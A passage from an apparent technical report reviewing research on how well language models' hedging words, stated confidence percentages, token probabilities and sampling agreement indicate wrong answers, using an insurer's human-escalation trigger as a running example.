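| Task | Confidence in three sentences with "I think" | Value of "I think" |
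|---|---|---|
| What a policy covers | 0.80, 0.90, 1.00 | 0.90 |
| How to dispute a claim | 0.30, 0.50, 0.70 | 0.50 |

Suppose the insurer learns from the coverage questions that "I think" corresponds to a confidence of 0.90. It then sees two new coverage answers with "I think", where the model's confidence is 0.85 and 1.00. The errors are 0.05 and 0.10, an average of 0.075. If the insurer applies the same 0.90 to the three answers about disputes, the errors are 0.60, 0.40 and 0.20, an average of 0.40. The phrase is therefore informative within the coverage task, but applying its value from that task to disputes is badly misleading.

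### The same word at different levels of confidence

Liu and Cohan ran this test on 13 models and 11 datasets. The models ranged from the small Qwen3-0.6B to GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the questions included trivia about obscure people, school science, common sense and spotting false statements. They counted only hedges that a model used at least ten times, and treated sentences with no hedge as a separate category. The table gives results for six models. The last two columns show how closely the ranking of hedges by confidence on one task matches the ranking on another. A score of 1 means the order is the same, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

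| Model | Error within a task | Error across tasks | Ranking match, with unhedged sentences | Ranking match, hedges only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

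For GPT-5, a value learned on one task differed from the model's actual confidence by 11 percentage points on new questions from that task and by 26 points on questions from a different task. The error was larger for all 13 models when the task changed.

A model's confidence when it uses a given hedging word can vary widely between datasets. When Qwen3-32B wrote "probably", its average confidence was 0.58 on SimpleQA, a set of short and deliberately hard factual questions, and 0.96 on SciQ, a set of school science questions. Its average for "possibly" on SciQ was 0.86, far higher than for "probably" on SimpleQA. A program that ranked the two words by their ordinary meanings would escalate the SciQ answer first, even though the model was, on average, more confident in it.

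A hedge's value varies between tasks largely because the tasks differ in difficulty. For eight of the 13 models, the correlation between a hedge's value on a task and the model's accuracy on that task was 0.6 or higher. These models seem to use the same few phrases on easy and hard questions alike. An insurer may learn as much about its assistant's confidence from the topic of a question as from the hedge in the answer.

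A small error across tasks doesn't necessarily mean that a model's hedges distinguish between levels of confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest error, at 0.12, but the values of its hedges were very close together. On a typical task, their standard deviation was only 8% of their average. If a model used every hedge at a confidence of about 0.9, the values would transfer perfectly between tasks, but readers couldn't use the hedges to tell when the model was more or less confident. Liu and Cohan found that larger models within a family generally used hedges more consistently, but were no better at separating them by confidence.

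### Whether the model hedges and which hedge it picks

The rankings look more stable across tasks than the values do because they include unhedged sentences, which kept much the same place in every ranking while the hedges around them changed places. Qwen3-32B scored 0.88 for consistency of ranking across tasks, but only 0.27 when Liu and Cohan removed the unhedged sentences and ranked the hedges alone. Scores fell for 11 of the 13 models, and Gemini 3 Flash dropped from 0.76 to almost zero.

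A trigger that escalates any hedged answer is likely to be more reliable than one that escalates only certain hedges. The difference in confidence between hedged and unhedged answers is fairly consistent across tasks, but the difference between one hedge and another may reverse. An insurer that escalates "presumably" but not "apparently" may therefore end up escalating the more confident answers when customers ask about a different subject.

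The drop exaggerates the disorder somewhat, because a ranking doesn't reflect the size of the gaps. Qwen3-32B's values for "probably" and "likely" never differed by more than 5 points, so their order hardly matters. Its value for "possibly" was lower than its value for "probably" on all 11 tasks, by 3 to 43 points. Two or three broad groups of words may therefore be worth keeping for a model like this one, if the insurer checks them on its own questions, but a finer scale is probably not worth building.

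A model can even be more confident when it hedges than when it doesn't. On the school science questions, GPT-5's average confidence was 0.74 in sentences with no hedge and 0.81 in sentences with "most likely". A rule that escalated answers containing "most likely" would have sent humans answers in which GPT-5 was, on average, more confident than in the unhedged answers it let through. The mismatch can be larger in single answers. Qwen3-32B wrote "I am uncertain that Veselin Vujović was born in Belgrade, Serbia", although its further answers were all consistent with the statement.

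All these figures come from models instructed to hedge. Liu and Cohan told each model to convey its uncertainty by "precisely hedging" its answer, with at most one hedge per sentence, and added "Provide only your hedged answer". That could reasonably be read as a request to hedge every time. The answers were also short, usually a sentence or two. The study therefore shows what hedges mean when an operator asks for them, but not how often models hedge without being asked.

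### How far instructions help

Yona and colleagues had already tested this on five models from the GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and first Gemini generations. They asked the models factual questions with no instruction about uncertainty. The models never hedged, even when their sampled answers contradicted each other, so a trigger based on hedging would not have escalated any of the questions to a human.

To compare wording with confidence, Yona and colleagues score each statement's decisiveness, which is the probability a reader would give it judging by the wording alone. The faithfulness of an answer is then

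faithfulness = 1 − average gap between decisiveness and confidence,

with the average taken over the statements in the answer. Suppose the assistant's intrinsic confidence that the policy covers the charger is 0.75. If it writes "Your policy covers the charger", decisiveness is 1, the gap is 0.25 and faithfulness is 0.75. If it writes "probably covers", and readers take "probably" as 0.70, faithfulness rises to 0.95.

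The overall score for a model gives equal weight to every level of confidence from 0 to 1. A model that never hedges is therefore off by 0.5 on average, which makes 0.5 the baseline score. Without instructions, the five models scored between 0.52 and 0.57. When the prompt told them to hedge if they were uncertain, the best results were 0.63 for GPT-4 and 0.70 for Gemini Ultra, both on questions about obscure people and works, and most other scores stayed below 0.60. The models did hedge more, but often on answers they gave consistently, and they still gave inconsistent answers without hedging.

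Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, repeated the test with 16 models and ten datasets. Average scores ran from 0.36 to 0.54 without instructions and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best of several simple prompts for each dataset. The exact wording of the simple prompts made little difference. A longer prompt, which described the model as an agent with an excellent sense of its own certainty and gave examples of hedging phrases, helped more. On the questions about obscure people and works, it raised GPT-4o mini from 0.57 to 0.75 and Llama 3.1 70B from 0.53 to about 0.73. The examples alone brought GPT-4o mini to about 0.69, so they accounted for much of its gain. People preferred answers from the longer prompt to those from a simple prompt in 83% of comparisons. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts current leading models at 0.5 to 0.7, so the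 problem persists in models newer than those Yona and colleagues first tested.

A faithfulness score of 0.75 rather than 0.5 may mean very little for escalation, because a model can reach 0.75 without varying its hedges. Suppose a model words every answer at even odds, so its decisiveness is always 0.5. If its confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average gap between the two is 0.25, and the model scores 0.75. Under the same assumption, a model that puts "probably" in every answer, at a decisiveness of 0.7, scores 0.71. Neither model's hedges would help a clerk, since every answer would go into the queue. A higher score can therefore come from better-placed hedges or simply from more of them, and the score alone doesn't show which.

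Some evidence suggests that the second explanation accounts for part of the gain. Liu and Cohan tried an instruction adapted from *MetaFaith* on four models and measured how much the values of their hedges varied. The spread shrank in all four, and in Llama 3.1 8B it fell from 29% of the average value to 13%. The models' wording may now better match their confidence as a human reader would judge it, but the individual hedges became harder to tell apart. An insurer that tries such a prompt should check what share of answers the model then hedges, and whether it hedges the inconsistent ones more often.

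The gains also seem not to carry over to reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) scored the wording of that working step by step and found that *MetaFaith*-style prompts had almost no effect on faithfulness. It also compared two ordinary models with versions given extra training on worked solutions. On graduate-level science questions, the average decisiveness of Qwen2.5-7B's wording fell from 0.96 to 0.58 after this training, while one measure of its internal confidence rose slightly, from 0.91 to 0.93. The working had filled up with hesitation and self-correction that didn't reflect lower confidence, so a trigger that searches it for "wait" or "maybe" would be responding to the model's style.

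The result also depends on how researchers estimate confidence. Gani and colleagues applied three estimates to the same reasoning, based on token probabilities, the model's internal activations and sampling agreement. Decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the token-probability estimate but only 0.10 with sampling agreement. A low faithfulness score may therefore partly reflect the choice of estimate. "The model's own confidence" may not even be a single quantity that a model could put into words.

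Part of the problem is that models struggle to put a known probability into words. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested this without involving the models' own confidence. They gave nine models a set of numerical predictions and asked them to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, and one of seven for how certain the prediction was. The models generally chose the same phrase for the same input, but their choices often didn't follow the order of the numbers or left some phrases unused, especially when describing certainty. Giving the models the summary figures, so that they had nothing to calculate, didn't fix this.

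That seems to conflict with the result of Petridis and colleagues, whose largest models converted numbers to phrases and back with an error of only a few points. Model size and task probably explain the difference. Six of Cerda-Mardini and colleagues' nine models have between four and eight billion parameters, a size at which Petridis and colleagues also found poor results. Describing how firm an estimate is may also be harder than describing how likely an event is.

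### From confidence to accuracy

The insurer needs to know whether an answer is right, and a model can be confident and wrong. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, assign each hedge a value based on how often the answers containing it are correct, rather than on the model's intrinsic confidence. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning, GPT-4o used "fairly certain" in 31 answers, and 20 of those were right. The phrase's value for that model on that task is therefore 20/31, or about 65%.

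The tests covered seven models on seven datasets, including mathematics, medicine and law. Values learned from one part of a dataset differed from the accuracy on the rest by about 8 percentage points on average, and from the accuracy on a different dataset by about 18. The order of the hedges also changed between datasets, with a ranking match of 0.21 on average and 0.37 for the best model.

Liu and Cohan found the same pattern with confidence in place of accuracy, so a model's hedges are only loosely linked to how confident it is. The accuracy results alone could not have shown this, because a model could use hedges consistently for its own confidence, and that confidence could still be a poor match for its accuracy.

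Hedges also rarely identified answers that were almost sure to be wrong. Only 4 of the 49 combinations of model and dataset had any common hedge whose answers were less than 10% accurate. An insurer that escalates only the most doubtfully worded answers should still expect a fair number of false alarms.

The insurer therefore needs to check a separate sample of hedged answers for each kind of question. If 85% of "probably" answers about cover turn out to be right, that is weak evidence of how often "probably" answers about disputed claims are right, and the insurer should measure the rate again when it adds a new product. The samples also have to be reasonably large. With 20 right answers out of 31, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 81%. Pooling the hedges into one group, as a yes-or-no trigger does, makes it much easier to collect a usable sample.

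### Errors made with full confidence

Even hedges that tracked a model's confidence perfectly would miss every error the model makes consistently, such as a wrong answer about rentals based on last year's policy terms. Hedging such an answer would make it less faithful to the model's confidence.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call such cases self-consistent errors, meaning that the model's main answer is wrong and 15 further samples all mean the same thing. They tested nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more.

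Improving a model can therefore reduce the share of its errors that hedging can catch. Suppose a small model makes 100 errors on a set of questions, 30 of them self-consistent, and a larger model makes the same 30 but only 20 others. Even if hedges perfectly reflected each model's confidence, escalation could catch at most 70 of the small model's 100 errors (70%) and 20 of the larger model's 50 (40%). Customers would still be better off with the larger model because it makes fewer errors in total. But a manager who sees fewer hedges and fewer complaints might conclude that the trigger is working well, when most of the remaining errors are ones it can't catch.

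Tan and colleagues also measured how well agreement between samples separates wrong answers from right ones. On four models, a method based on this agreement reached an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied between samples. For self-consistent errors, which by definition don't vary, it scored between 0.36 and 0.54, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The score can fall below 0.5 because some right answers vary a little between samples, so the method rates them as more likely to be wrong than the self-consistent errors.

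*Pinocchio* (2026) reports that several sampling-based methods performed near chance at detecting Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers to hard reasoning questions, although they worked on easy factual ones. Drawing more samples didn't help. If a model's intrinsic confidence is such a poor guide to whether it is right, a hedge that faithfully reports that confidence will be just as uninformative.

Different models often don't share self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. A second model could therefore expose many errors that come from quirks of the first model's training. It would not expose the rental error if the insurer had given both models last year's terms. Someone would have to compare the answer with the current policy to catch that error.

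## Hedged wording, stated numbers and token probabilities compared

The insurer can measure its assistant's uncertainty without hedges by asking the model for a confidence percentage, looking up the probability the model assigned to the text it wrote, or asking the same question ten times and counting how often the same answer comes back. None of these signals is best for every model. When the prompt asks for hedging, hedges separate right answers from wrong ones about as well as stated percentages do on average, but models differ widely. Claude Sonnet 4's hedges are far more informative than its percentages, while the reverse is true of GPT-5. Researchers have also disagreed about whether stated percentages beat token probabilities, largely because they measured different things under similar names.

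### How to score the wording

Hedges are already in the draft, so they only need to be scored. A keyword list can do this with almost no computation, but it has the blind spots described earlier. A second language model can instead read the draft and return a number. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) tried two prompts for this. The short one has the judging model score a sentence from 0 to 100 based only on its tone. The long one, adapted from Yona and colleagues, has the model list each claim in the answer and score it separately, which suits drafts that hedge one point and assert another.

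The long prompt gives the top score of 1.0 to a reply that makes no claim, such as "I don't know which episode you're referring to", because the reply contains nothing to doubt. A program that escalates low-scoring replies to a human would therefore send this one straight to the customer.

For their own solution, Tao and colleagues trained a small scorer on hedged sentences. It consists of DistilRoBERTa, a compact model that processes text but doesn't generate it, and an added final layer that outputs a number between 0 and 1. They trained one version on the confidence level that a language model was meant to convey in each sentence, and the other on human ratings. The table shows the typical (root mean square) distance from the average human rating, along with the cost and time of scoring one model's answers to SimpleQA, the set of hard factual questions mentioned earlier.

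| Scorer | Typical error, in points | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, claim by claim | 17 | $3.12 | 638 seconds |
| GPT-5, short prompt | 14 | $0.53 | 678 seconds |
| Small scorer, trained on intended levels | 9 | Near zero | 1.3 seconds |
| Small scorer, trained on human ratings | 7 | Near zero | 1.3 seconds |

The comparison somewhat favors the last scorer, which was trained on the same survey that supplied the test, while GPT-5 was given only a prompt. But the small scorer is also faster, which matters to an insurer that has to check every draft before sending it. There is also less room for the small scorer's prior knowledge of the facts to affect its scores, a problem that Belem and colleagues found in larger models.

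Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, argue against giving a hedge a single number, because readers disagree about what it means. They place each hedge in a range of statements, have several models rate each statement three times, and fit the ratings with a Beta distribution, a curve with two parameters, α and β. The average rating is α/(α + β), and the sum α + β is larger when the ratings agree more closely. With α = 7 and β = 3, most ratings fall in a broad band around 0.7. With α = 0.7 and β = 0.3, the average is still 0.7, but most ratings lie near 0 or near 1. An insurer might reasonably send answers with the second kind of hedge to a clerk, even if answers with the first kind can go out. The weakness of this method is that the ratings come from models, and customers may still disagree about a hedge that models read the same way.

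### How to get the other three signals

The insurer has to ask the model to state its confidence. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) used a prompt that requests the model's best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the guess is correct. A program reads the number and removes it before the draft goes to the customer. This adds only a few words of output. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) found that models mostly gave values between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. That leaves about five values in regular use, so the insurer has fewer thresholds to choose from than a scale of 0 to 100 suggests.

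Token probability comes from the way a model writes. The model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. To score an answer of n tokens, researchers usually take the geometric mean of the probabilities of the tokens the model chose:

token probability = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose the assistant answers a question about an appeal deadline with "30 calendar days", and the three tokens had probabilities of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. Their product is 0.216, and its cube root is 0.6. Taking the root corrects for length. Without it, a six-token answer with a probability of 0.6 for each token would score 0.047, even though its tokens were just as probable on average.

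To measure sampling agreement, the system generates repeated answers and compares them with the original, as in the previous section. Researchers use the result to estimate intrinsic confidence, so it is the closest thing to a direct measure of the confidence that hedges are supposed to express. It is also the most expensive signal. Tian and colleagues drew ten answers per question, and found that drawing 20 from ChatGPT brought no meaningful gain in calibration. Ten extra answers make each enquiry roughly eleven times as expensive, before counting the cost of checking which answers mean the same thing. Xiong and colleagues also tried varying the question between samples, by paraphrasing it or by adding a false hint such as "I think the answer might be ...". The idea behind the hints is that a model, like a person, is more easily swayed by a wrong suggestion when it is unsure.

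Hedged wording, stated confidence and sampling agreement can all be used through a text-only interface. Token probabilities can be used only if the provider returns them, and many commercial providers don't. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add that customers and downstream software see only the text in any case. They also found no calibration results in the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. An insurer therefore can't look up which signal to trust for the model it is buying and has to test the signals itself.

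### When token probability measures the phrasing

In the appeal example, the token "30" matters most to the customer, and it had a probability of only 0.4. Suppose the assistant instead writes a full sentence, "You have 30 days to appeal", with the same 0.4 for "30" and 0.99 for each of the other five words. The geometric mean rises to 0.85 because the other words are predictable, even though the model's confidence in the deadline has not changed.

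Token probability can also make a model look less certain than it is. If the model is certain of the period but could equally well write "30 days" or "one month", the first token of either phrase gets a probability of about 0.5, even though only the phrasing is in doubt. A false sentence can score well if each word follows naturally from the ones before it, as in Xiong and colleagues' example, "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows". Token probability measures how likely the words were, which matches confidence in the claim only when the answer is short and has one obvious wording.

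Hedges add a small distortion to token-probability scores. "Probably" is a token, so if the model writes "your policy probably covers the charger", the score includes how likely the model was to write "probably" at that point. A hedge that the model was very likely to use would raise the score of the answer it is meant to weaken.

### Hedging with and without an instruction

Tao and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of hedges with the other signals. To build a large set of hedged sentences with human ratings, they first gave four models (GPT-5, Grok-3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) 200 questions from SimpleQA along with the correct answers. The models worded each answer at five levels of confidence, the lowest of which was a refusal to answer, producing 40,000 sentences. The researchers drew 10,000 of these and had five crowd workers rate how confident each one sounded, from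 0 to 100.

Some of the 50,000 ratings made little sense. For example, some workers gave 100 to outright refusals, although they had been instructed to give 0. The researchers identified the workers who consistently gave refusals 0, calculated the average and standard deviation of those workers' ratings at each level of confidence, and dropped every rating more than one standard deviation from the average. That left 12,762 ratings, about a quarter of the total. The final test set contains the 1,622 sentences that still had at least three ratings.

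The filter removes careless workers, but it also removes careful ones who read a phrase unusually. Tao and colleagues say that 30% and 70% are both reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple", and a narrow band around the average will often exclude at least one of them. The small scorer's typical error of 7 points therefore measures how well it predicts a consensus formed after much of the disagreement was removed. A particular clerk's reading could easily differ from the scorer's by more than 7 points.

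Tao and colleagues then used the scorer to test ten models on SimpleQA. The plain prompt asked only for an answer of at most one sentence. A second prompt also told the model to hedge if it was uncertain, and a third asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100. For most models, they also tested a form of sampling agreement that groups answers by meaning. The table gives the AUROC for six of the ten models.

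| Model | Hedges, plain prompt | Hedges, told to hedge | Stated number | Sampling agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 | – |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 | – |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.73 |

With the plain prompt, hedges were nearly useless for most models, and their average AUROC across all ten was 0.56. The instruction raised that average to 0.68, just above the 0.67 for stated numbers, and each of these two signals did better on five of the ten models. An insurer that relies on hedges its assistant volunteers is therefore using the weakest signal available, and can improve it considerably by adding a single sentence to the prompt.

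The instruction did very little for GPT-5, whose AUROC went from 0.50 to 0.53. A hedge trigger on that model would have caught barely more errors than a random choice of the same number of answers. Its stated numbers reached 0.72, which made them a better guide to its errors than its wording. Claude Sonnet 4 shows the opposite pattern, with hedges at 0.82 and stated numbers no better than chance. Both models date from 2025, and their successors may behave differently. But the contrast shows that results from one model are not a sound basis for choosing a signal for another.

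When Tao and colleagues let GPT-5 reason through each question before answering, using about 1,000 extra tokens, its hedging improved substantially under both prompts. A test of hedging is valid only for the reasoning setting used, so an operator who turns reasoning down to save money should repeat the test.

Part of the AUROC in these results comes from refusals, because Tao and colleagues count a reply such as "I don't know" as an answer with zero confidence. Suppose a model would get ten questions right and ten wrong, and words all its answers identically. Its AUROC is 0.5. If it instead refuses five of the questions it would have got wrong, those five rank below every right answer, and the AUROC rises to 0.75 without any hedging. Some of Claude Sonnet 4's gain could have come from refusals, because an instruction about uncertainty may prompt more of them as well as more hedges. A refusal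 is still a good reason to involve a clerk, but the insurer's program has to recognise it, and a search for words like "probably" and "might" would miss "I don't have that information".

Hedges did less well on easier questions. Tao and colleagues tested three of the models on two more question sets, NQ-Open, which comes from real search queries, and PopQA, which covers facts about people, places and works. Even with the instruction, hedges had a lower AUROC than stated numbers in five of the six combinations of model and question set. For GPT-5 mini on NQ-Open, hedges scored 0.60 and stated numbers scored 0.74. Two of the three models had open weights, so the researchers could also read their token probabilities. For both models, token probabilities had a higher AUROC than instructed hedges on all three question sets. For Qwen3-235B on SimpleQA, token probabilities scored 0.78 and instructed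 hedges scored 0.70.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers found better results for hedged wording. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, compared hedged wording, stated numbers and token probabilities in 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Hedged wording performed best on average, by roughly 10% in both AUROC and calibration error.

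Several features of that study probably favored hedging in the comparison. The models wrote brief reasoning before answering, and the researchers computed token probability over the whole response, so predictable words in the reasoning could obscure the low-probability ones, as in the appeal example. Llama 4 Maverick scored the hedges after only a small check of its reliability as a judge. Small models often failed to follow the instructions or left out any sign of uncertainty, and the judge tended to rate such replies as uncertain. Many of these replies were also wrong, which raised the AUROC for hedging even though the models had expressed no doubt. For a hedge trigger, the later SimpleQA results are safer to rely on because the small scorer uses only the text of the answer.

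In the 80-model study, hedges separated right from wrong answers on average more than 10% better in subjects such as mathematics and physics than in law, history and other subjects that depend on recall. Questions about what a policy covers are probably closer to the recall subjects, so hedges may be less reliable for the insurer.

### The same answers, read in different prompts

An answer has no single token probability, because the score depends on the text that comes before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured this effect in five open models of seven to nine billion parameters on four question sets, for 20 combinations in total. Each model answered every question with a guess and a probability, using Tian and colleagues' prompt. Kim and Kang then varied the text before the answer and measured the token probability each time, keeping the answer,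 the stated probability and the right-or-wrong label fixed.

| Signal, for identical answers | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token probability, after the bare question | 0.57 |
| Token probability, in the prompt that produced the answer | 0.76 |
| Stated confidence | 0.70 |

With the same model, answers and grading, stated confidence looks clearly better than token probability if the probabilities are read after the bare question, but worse if they are read in the original prompt. Token probability ranked answers better when read in the original prompt in all 20 combinations. The better signal changed in 13 of them, and in eight the change was too large to put down to chance. Four larger models, of up to 72 billion parameters, showed a similar or greater shift.

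Most of the difference came from the instruction to give only a short guess. Adding such an instruction to the bare question raised token probability's AUROC from 0.55 to 0.72, while asking for a probability barely changed the ranking. This is probably because a chat model with no instructions tends to begin with a full sentence, so when the researchers forced a bare name or date into that position, the score partly measured how unusual such a short reply was. In a multiple-choice version, where the model could only answer with a letter, the shift was much smaller for four of the five models.

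The prompt also changes the level of the scores. The average token probability was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 in the original prompt. If the insurer set a threshold of 0.5 using the original prompt and later switched to the bare question, it could go from escalating very few answers to escalating nearly all of them. The practical rule is to measure token probability in the prompt that produced the answer and to reset the threshold whenever that prompt changes.

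Stated confidence also depended on phrasing. Kim and Kang put answers they had chosen after the word "Guess:" and had each model supply only the probability. On trivia questions with several accepted answers, models gave the standard form 11 points more confidence than another listed form, although both were correct. A correct answer received only 6 points more than a plausible wrong answer from another model. In 46% of such pairs the two received the same number, and in 22% the wrong answer received more. Models did give very low numbers to absurd answers, such as the answer to a different question. Stated confidence may therefore catch a nonsensical draft but miss one that gives last year's deadline instead of this year's, which is the kind of error the insurer should worry about.

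### Why earlier studies disagreed

Three widely cited studies seem to contradict one another, but most of the conflict disappears once their measurement methods are compared. Kim and Kang examined those methods without rerunning the studies. Tian and colleagues found stated confidence better calibrated than the model's own probabilities. Xiong and colleagues found stated confidence overconfident and got better results from agreement between samples. *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2024) found token probability more accurate than verbalized confidence.

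The providers of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude did not supply token probabilities at the time, so Tian and colleagues drew ten answers to each question and used the share that matched the most common one. Their "conditional probability" is therefore a measure of sampling agreement. Their main result also concerns calibration. On trivia questions, GPT-4's calibration error fell from 0.078 with agreement to 0.024 with stated numbers. They measured discrimination as the average accuracy of the answers kept when a system keeps the most confident ones first. This hardly changed for GPT-4, which scored 0.950 with agreement and 0.937 with stated numbers. For Claude 1, agreement was clearly better, at 0.915 against 0.839. These discrimination scores give an insurer little reason to prefer stated numbers as a trigger.

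In one condition of the same study, the models expressed their confidence by choosing from a fixed list of phrases running from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance". The researchers converted these phrases to numbers using a survey of 123 people. GPT-4's phrases ranked its answers about as well as its numbers did, with 0.931 against 0.937 on trivia and 0.835 against 0.843 on school science. So words need not be worse than numbers for expressing confidence. However, choosing a phrase from a list when asked for confidence is quite different from writing "probably" in a sentence unprompted.

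Xiong and colleagues worked mainly with reasoning tasks, including arithmetic, law and ethics, where all the signals do poorly. They described the gap between stated confidence and methods that use token probabilities as narrow, for example an AUROC of 0.522 for stated confidence against 0.605 for token probabilities. The first figure is close to chance and the second is not much better, so neither method would be of much use to a clerk, and that matters more than which one scored higher.

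Ni and colleagues compared token probabilities with a one-word statement of confidence. They read the probabilities in the prompt that produced the answers, the setting Kim and Kang found favourable to them, and had the model add "certain" or "uncertain" after each answer. They then counted how often each signal indicated certainty on a right answer or uncertainty on a wrong one. For Llama 2, the word did so 45% of the time, and token probability, with a threshold tuned on similar questions, did so 73% of the time.

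That result is less decisive than it looks, because Llama 2 answered only 30% of the questions correctly. A rule that called every answer uncertain would have been right 70% of the time, and the tuned threshold came close to that rule by marking 88% of answers as uncertain. The published figures are detailed enough to calculate an AUROC for each signal as a yes-or-no trigger, using the formula for two-valued signals given earlier.

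| Model | Escalated by the word | Escalated by token probability | AUROC, word | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 19% | 88% | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Mistral 7B | 48% | 90% | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 19% | 69% | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| ChatGPT | 21% | 64% | 0.57 | 0.65 |

By this calculation, token probability works better than the one-word label for the two OpenAI models, equally well for Llama 2 and worse for Mistral. The calculation somewhat understates the value of token probability, because a single threshold discards most of the ranking that a continuous score provides. Ni and colleagues found that the full score generally correlates better with accuracy than the label does. Still, much of the advantage they report comes from escalating far more answers. They also found that the best threshold differed greatly between question sets, so the insurer would need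 checked answers to its own customers' questions before it could use token probability. The one-word label needs no tuning, but it missed many errors. For ChatGPT, 42% of all answers were both wrong and marked "certain".

A model's wording and its token probabilities were only loosely related in individual answers. Across the models and question sets that Ni and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between them ranged from 0.13 to 0.38. It usually rose above 0.7 when the researchers sorted answers into ten groups by token probability and compared the averages. The wording therefore follows token probability as a broad trend, but this is little help to a system that must decide about one draft at a time.

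### Accuracy signals inside the model

A model's stated confidence could be poor because the model has no information about its own errors, or because it has that information but its text doesn't reflect it. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found evidence for the second explanation in models of seven to eight billion parameters from three families.

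The researchers had each model answer each question 50 times to measure how often it was right. They then fitted a simple linear formula, called a probe, to predict that success rate from the model's activations, the thousands of numbers it computes internally as it processes a prompt. The prompt didn't mention confidence, and the researchers took the activations before the model had written anything. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy. A second probe predicted the confidence the model would state if asked.

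Each probe defines a direction in the space of activations. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. For the accuracy and stated-confidence probes, it stayed below 0.04 at every layer of the model. Unrelated directions are common in spaces with thousands of dimensions, so Miao and Ungar also compared sets of ten directions for each property. The two sets were about as far apart as randomly chosen ones. The percentage that the model states seems to have little to do with the part of its activations that best predicts whether it will be right.

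The relationship became worse when one prompt asked for both a confidence rating and a solution. Using a related method that compares average activations for high and low values, Miao and Ungar found a similarity of up to +0.26 when the model only had to rate its confidence, and as low as −0.63 when it also had to solve the problem. They attribute this to interference from reasoning. But their combined prompt asks for the rating first, and they took the activations before the model wrote anything. The drop therefore can't come from written reasoning, and the instruction to solve the problem seems to be enough to cause it.

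The insurer could therefore ask for confidence in a separate query, which is easy to test, but there is no strong reason to expect it to help. When Tian and colleagues had ChatGPT answer first and give a probability in a second turn, its calibration error on trivia questions rose from 0.068 to 0.131. Their set-up differed in that ChatGPT could see its own answer when it gave the rating, and a model may be less overconfident when estimating its chances on a question than when rating an answer it has already given.

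Miao and Ungar brought the two signals together by using the accuracy probe to set a target for each question, then adjusting the model's activations to move its stated confidence towards that target. On mathematics problems, Mistral 7B's calibration error fell from 0.35 to 0.03. The corrected figure for each question is an average over 50 ratings, and the method needs full access to the model's weights, so a company that rents a model through a text interface can't use it. The study covers stated numbers, not hedges, but it is relevant to a hedge trigger because a model may word an answer confidently even when its activations contain a usable sign of trouble. In such cases, better prompts or training could in principle bring more of that sign into the wording.

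### The signals side by side

The AUROC figures below are the ranges that Tao and colleagues found on SimpleQA. The ranges cover different numbers of models, from two for token probability to ten for hedges and stated numbers, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Signal | Access needed | Extra cost per answer | Discrimination (AUROC) | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges, plain prompt | Text only | Near zero with a word list or small scorer | 0.47–0.76 | Most models' unprompted hedges barely separate right from wrong |
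| Hedges, told to hedge | Text only | The same, plus a line in the prompt | 0.53–0.82 | Depends heavily on the model, and single hedges shift in meaning between tasks |
| Stated confidence | Text only | A few tokens | 0.49–0.84 | Clusters at 80–100% and barely separates right answers from plausible wrong ones |
| Token probability | Probabilities from the provider, or open weights | Near zero | 0.71–0.78 | Reflects phrasing, and changes with the prompt in which it is read |
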